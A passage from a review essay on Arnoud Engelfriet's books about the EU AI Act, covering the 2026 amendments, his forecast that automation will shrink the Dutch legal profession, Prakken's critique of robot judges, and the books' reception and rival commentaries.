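|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products under Annex I | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 |
| Prohibited practices | Eight | Ten, with new bans on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| AI literacy of staff | Ensure a sufficient level, as far as possible | Support its development, with no guaranteed level for any individual |
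| Sensitive data for bias tests | Open to providers of high-risk systems | Also open to deployers and to providers of other systems and models |

Any timetable in the October 2025 handbook is therefore out of date, as is an ICTRecht cheat sheet with the 2026 and 2027 dates. The classification flowcharts need checking too, because the amended Article 6 is more precise about what counts as a safety component. The Commission also published draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026. Wijnant (2026), in *AI Act alert*, warns that they may bring more systems into the high-risk class. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, explain that the guidelines cover only classification and that guidance on the duties will come later.

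The changes affect the commentary more directly. It discusses the rules on sensitive data under Article 10(5), but these have since moved to Article 4a. That article, Article 60a and Annex XIV did not exist when Engelfriet finished the book. His explanations of the roles and of most high-risk requirements should still be accurate.

The EU has postponed only part of the AI Act. The transparency duties began on 2 August 2026, although providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to mark their output. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission also gained powers in August to demand access to the most advanced models, and that its evaluation unit has 36 people.

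ICTRecht's July post on the amendments is unsigned, so its opinions may not be Engelfriet's. The firm describes the new literacy rule as a shift from guaranteeing a result to making an effort. That overstates the change, because the old rule already required only an organisation's best effort. The firm also points out that regulators may not insist on a particular training course, even though it sells such courses itself.

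## His forecast for the legal profession and the Dutch response to his work

Engelfriet wrote his handbook to prepare lawyers for a new kind of work, and in his columns for Advocatie he predicts that they will lose much of what they do now. He makes this forecast in the undated column mentioned earlier, whose title means roughly that anyone who expects a robot as a colleague understands nothing about legal tech. He was responding to an article in the newspaper NRC, in which a specialist at the bank ABN Amro said that advocates do creative work that is very hard to automate. Engelfriet agrees. He sees no program coming that can sense what a judge wants to hear or find the one bright spot in a bleak case, but he doesn't think this will save the profession.

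### Fewer advocates, and no robot in a gown

He compares the change to the railways' switch from steam to electricity. Stokers became redundant and drivers had to relearn their trade, but nobody built a robot to shovel fuel. He expects software to change legal procedures in the same way, without imitating the people who now carry them out. His example is e-Court, a private Dutch arbitration service. He admits it was controversial, because consumers did not realise they had ended up in arbitration, with a "robot judge" involved. He still calls it textbook innovation, because it cut costs, sped up proceedings and used AI to settle standard matters in a standard way.

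The forecast depends on several premises, the first being that most court work is standard. This supports the forecast only if someone can recognise a standard case without investigating it first. An unpaid invoice looks standard until the customer mentions that the goods arrived broken. The customer may not know that this is a defence, and part of an advocate's job is to uncover such facts.

He also assumes that a procedure without advocates would be lawful and that people would accept it. Dutch law reserves representation in larger civil cases to advocates, so either legislators have to change the law or the parties have to settle their dispute outside the courts, as the parties in e-Court's cases did. Better software would not have resolved the complaint of consumers who didn't know they were in arbitration.

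Engelfriet takes a third premise, that faster work means fewer lawyers, from somebody quoted in the NRC article. This holds only if demand stays about the same when the price falls. Many people with a small dispute or a simple contract hire nobody, and NDA Lynn was meant for them, so it may have taken very little work from lawyers. Another writer for Advocatie also expected routine advice to become automated, but welcomed this as help for people with simple social-law problems. The writer thought human advocates would be busy with new and complex areas of law.

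Engelfriet's last premise is that unusual cases will be rare. He also seriously doubts that the new systems will allow for them, because people who design procedures seldom think about them. People who cannot raise such a case do not need an advocate to argue it. In his column on bias, however, he wanted human judges to hear unusual cases. The two columns are compatible if the one on bias describes what he wants and this one describes what he expects. But then advocates would lose some of their work because people who need their help can no longer use it, so a shrinking profession would not be evidence that the software works well.

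Engelfriet first predicts that automation will remove 80% of advocates, and later that 80% will get less work, which is a much milder claim. He gives no source for the figure and no date for either prediction. It is best to read the figure as "most" and not try to test its accuracy.

### How the lawyer drops out of contract review

The mechanism is clearer in a companion column, Advocatie's *Kunnen we stoppen met die robots in toga en met rechtershamer*. Engelfriet describes a company that introduces a tool for checking contracts:

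1. The tool marks odd clauses and missing amounts, but the lawyer still reads everything.
2. The lawyer finds that the tool is almost always right and starts to trust it.
3. The company leaves simple contracts to the tool, perhaps with a sample for a human to check.
4. The business department uses the tool directly and gets its contracts approved without the lawyer.
5. The company writes down what it accepts, such as how much liability is enough, or whether Swedish law is acceptable in a contract worth €10,000 a year. It can then sort contracts by how much scrutiny they need.

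This is more convincing than the forecast about courts, because a company can decide which risks to take with its own contracts without a judge's permission. Engelfriet also explains that the change is slow because existing legal procedures are proven to work and lawyers tend to avoid risk.

The weak point is the sample in step three. If a tool misses a serious problem in one contract out of 500, a lawyer who checks 50 has about a 90% chance of finding no miss, and will then trust the tool even more. Whether that matters depends on how much a single bad contract can cost.

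In *Hoe kan een robot nou ooit juridische teksten lezen*, Engelfriet describes lawyers' new role as that of specialists who do the difficult work that generalists can't do even with legal tech.

He had already written about the subject in 2017, in a three-page article for *Tijdschrift voor Internetrecht*, "De lawyerbot: de toekomst van de advocatuur?" ("The lawyerbot: the future of the legal profession?"). The title is a question, and his answer then may have differed from the one he gave in the column.

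### Predicting a judgment and deciding a case

The best-known Dutch argument against robot judges comes from Henry Prakken, a professor of legal informatics and legal argumentation at Groningen who also works on AI in Utrecht. In *Komt de robotrechter er aan?*, Prakken (2018) examined a program that was said to predict judgments of the European Court of Human Rights with 79% accuracy. The program counted words, and to predict the outcome of a judgment it needed a substantial part of that judgment's text, including much of the court's reasoning. The court found a violation in 84% of cases of the type studied, so always guessing "violation" would have been more accurate than using the program.

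Prakken's main objection would apply even to a more accurate program. A judge has to decide each case on its merits and give legal reasons, and the frequency of certain words in earlier judgments is not a legal reason.

In *De Juridische Voorspelindustrie* (2020), Bex and Prakken developed the point with a medical comparison. A doctor and a program that look for skin cancer are doing the same task, and a microscope can show which of them was right. A program that predicts judgments is doing a different task from the judge, because it succeeds whenever it matches the judge's decision, even if that decision was wrong. Its accuracy therefore does not measure the legal quality of the outcome.

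They also show how a prediction can rest on a correlation that is not a legal reason. Suppose a judge gives a suspended sentence to a defendant who would otherwise lose his job. Employment correlates with where people live, so a program may learn to predict prison for someone from the Schilderswijk, a poor part of The Hague, and a suspended sentence for someone from wealthy Wassenaar. The prediction might often be right, but no judge could cite where the defendant lives as a ground for the sentence. Engelfriet makes the same point with his example of the claimant from Amstelveen.

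Neither article names Engelfriet. Prakken was responding to a wider belief in the robot judge. He names, among others, Jaap van den Herik, who had claimed that computers would be judging cases by 2030, and Frits Bakker, then chair of the Dutch Council for the Judiciary, who wanted to automate routine cases. Engelfriet also makes fun of the idea of a robot in a gown. His claim is about how much work advocates will have, and they could lose most of it even if no judge is replaced.

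Bex and Prakken even describe one way this could happen. They have no objection in principle to litigants using predictions to decide whether to sue or accept a settlement. A company that litigates regularly can benefit from a program that is only slightly more accurate than the employee who would otherwise estimate the outcome, even if the program gives no legal reasons. If both sides get similar predictions, they have less to dispute and may settle before an advocate pleads the case.

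Prakken's article does bear on Engelfriet's premise about routine cases. In Prakken's view, full automation works only if a computer can establish the facts and nobody has to interpret them legally. A speeding fine meets both conditions, but a report of internet fraud doesn't, because someone has to decide from the victim's story whether the seller used what Dutch law calls cunning tricks. The victim lacks the expertise to do that, and an advocate who did it would in effect become part of the judiciary.

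Engelfriet could reply that this is why the procedure needs redesigning. If boxes to tick replaced the free text, more cases would be suitable for software. Prakken accepts that this can be enough for some types of case. But tick boxes disadvantage people whose story doesn't fit them, the odd cases that Engelfriet expects designers to forget.

Other Dutch scholars were cautious too. In *Het rijpingsproces van juridische technologie*, Van Noortwijk and De Mulder (2018) thought that people were probably overestimating legal tech, although it could do more than it could a few decades earlier. In December 2021, Custers, Dechesne and three Leiden colleagues argued in *Waarom (basis)kennis van AI onontbeerlijk is voor juristen* that AI could not replace human lawyers in every respect in the short or medium term, partly because legal work takes creativity, strategic insight and empathy. They allowed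 that it might do so if the legal system changed fundamentally without anyone noticing, which is quite close to what Engelfriet predicts.

### The forecast in 2026

Some of the technical assumptions on both sides are out of date. Engelfriet did not foresee software that could invent clever arguments or draft a settlement offer that acknowledges the other side's feelings, but language models now write both. They can also read a fraud victim's own account and suggest which legal terms apply, a task Prakken considered very hard in 2018, even in routine cases. Prakken's distinction between predicting and deciding still holds, because language models predict their legal reasons too, and someone with authority has to answer for the decision.

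The Dutch evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. In ICTRecht's 2025 study, chatbots produced usable first drafts of contract terms, the kind of production work Engelfriet expected lawyers to lose. But the bar association tells lawyers to check AI output by hand, and Mr. Online's 2026 report describes new work repairing faulty AI documents that clients bring in. For now, clients write the first draft and lawyers repair it, which is some way from Engelfriet's 80% forecast.

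Lawyers' experiences are a poor test of the forecast, though, because lawyers only meet the clients who still come to them, not people who settle a dispute with a letter from a chatbot. A much better test would be figures over several years on the number of advocates, the hours they spend on routine cases and the share of parties without a lawyer.

### Reviews, citations and use of the books

There is little independent evidence of how Dutch lawyers received the books. A short search found no review of any of them in a Dutch law journal. The closest thing in the trade press is an interview with him in the American publication TechTarget, but its author doesn't assess his reading of the law. Neither does the host of an American podcast about hiring, Rocket-Hire's *The Future Awaits! Navigating Global AI Ethics and Governance with Arnoud Engelfriet*, who introduced him warmly before the book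 was published.

The same search produced one scholarly citation, to the article "De lawyerbot", not to a book. Custers and colleagues list it in a footnote with other literature on AI in legal work and do not discuss it. They could not have cited the AI handbooks, the first of which appeared two years later. Counting citations in theses and government documents would need a more thorough search.

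The best-documented response to the handbook is its use in courses, mostly ICTRecht's own. The firm says it has trained at least 1,400 people, who are probably the largest identifiable group of the handbook's readers. They received the book with the course, so their number doesn't show that they would have chosen it. TechTarget reports that ICTRecht created the course to complement the book, whereas the firm's own account is the reverse. The handbook's American publisher offers lecturers free digital copies, but this doesn't show that any university has adopted the book.

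Reader reviews are missing too. The Dutch bookseller Managementboek showed none for the second edition of Engelfriet's commentary in October 2025, but the book had been out for only eight days. Wristers showed no ratings for the handbook's 2025/26 edition, and the American chain Books-A-Million had no reviews of his US edition. This is very weak evidence about the books, because people who buy legal reference works apparently don't rate them online. The Dutch bookshop Dominicanen also shows no reviews for Finck's *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a rival commentary by a law professor.

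The new editions are weak evidence of demand. Both main works reached a second edition within two years, and Wristers now directs customers looking for the first edition of Engelfriet's commentary to the new one. But ICTRecht needs an up-to-date text for its course, so it had reason to revise the handbook even if shop sales were modest. There are no public sales figures, and ICTRecht's praise for its own books isn't independent evidence of demand.

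The US edition is somewhat better evidence, because its publisher, Technics, is a separate company and presumably expected to sell copies. The edition has 268 pages and a list price of $64.95. But Technics made a commercial judgement, so a Dutch lawyer can't use it to assess whether Engelfriet interprets the Act correctly.

### The other commentaries

A Dutch lawyer who reads English has several alternatives to *The Annotated AI Act*. Wolters Kluwer published a much longer commentary in November 2024, edited by Pehlivan, Forgó and Valcke. Its chapter *Article 60 Testing of high risk AI systems in real world conditions* (2024) is 18 pages long, while Engelfriet covers the same article in about six. His shorter treatment may suit someone who wants a quick answer better than someone preparing a lawsuit.

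Finck's *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* also goes through the law article by article, and the publisher promises coverage of implementing acts and emerging soft law. *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* by Malgieri, González Fuster and colleagues (2026) is a commentary organised by theme. It came out on 24 June 2026, eight days after Parliament adopted the amendments to the Act, so it may not be based on the final text.

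The choice in Dutch seems smaller. Many Dutch lawyers would look first in *Tekst & Commentaar*, a series of concise commentaries on legislation. Wolters Kluwer's *Overzicht huidige en te verschijnen Tekst & Commentaar-delen* (2025) lists current and planned volumes as of 21 August 2025, including one on privacy and data protection but none devoted to the AI Act. If *De AI Act* is the Dutch version of Engelfriet's commentary, it had no counterpart in that series at the time.
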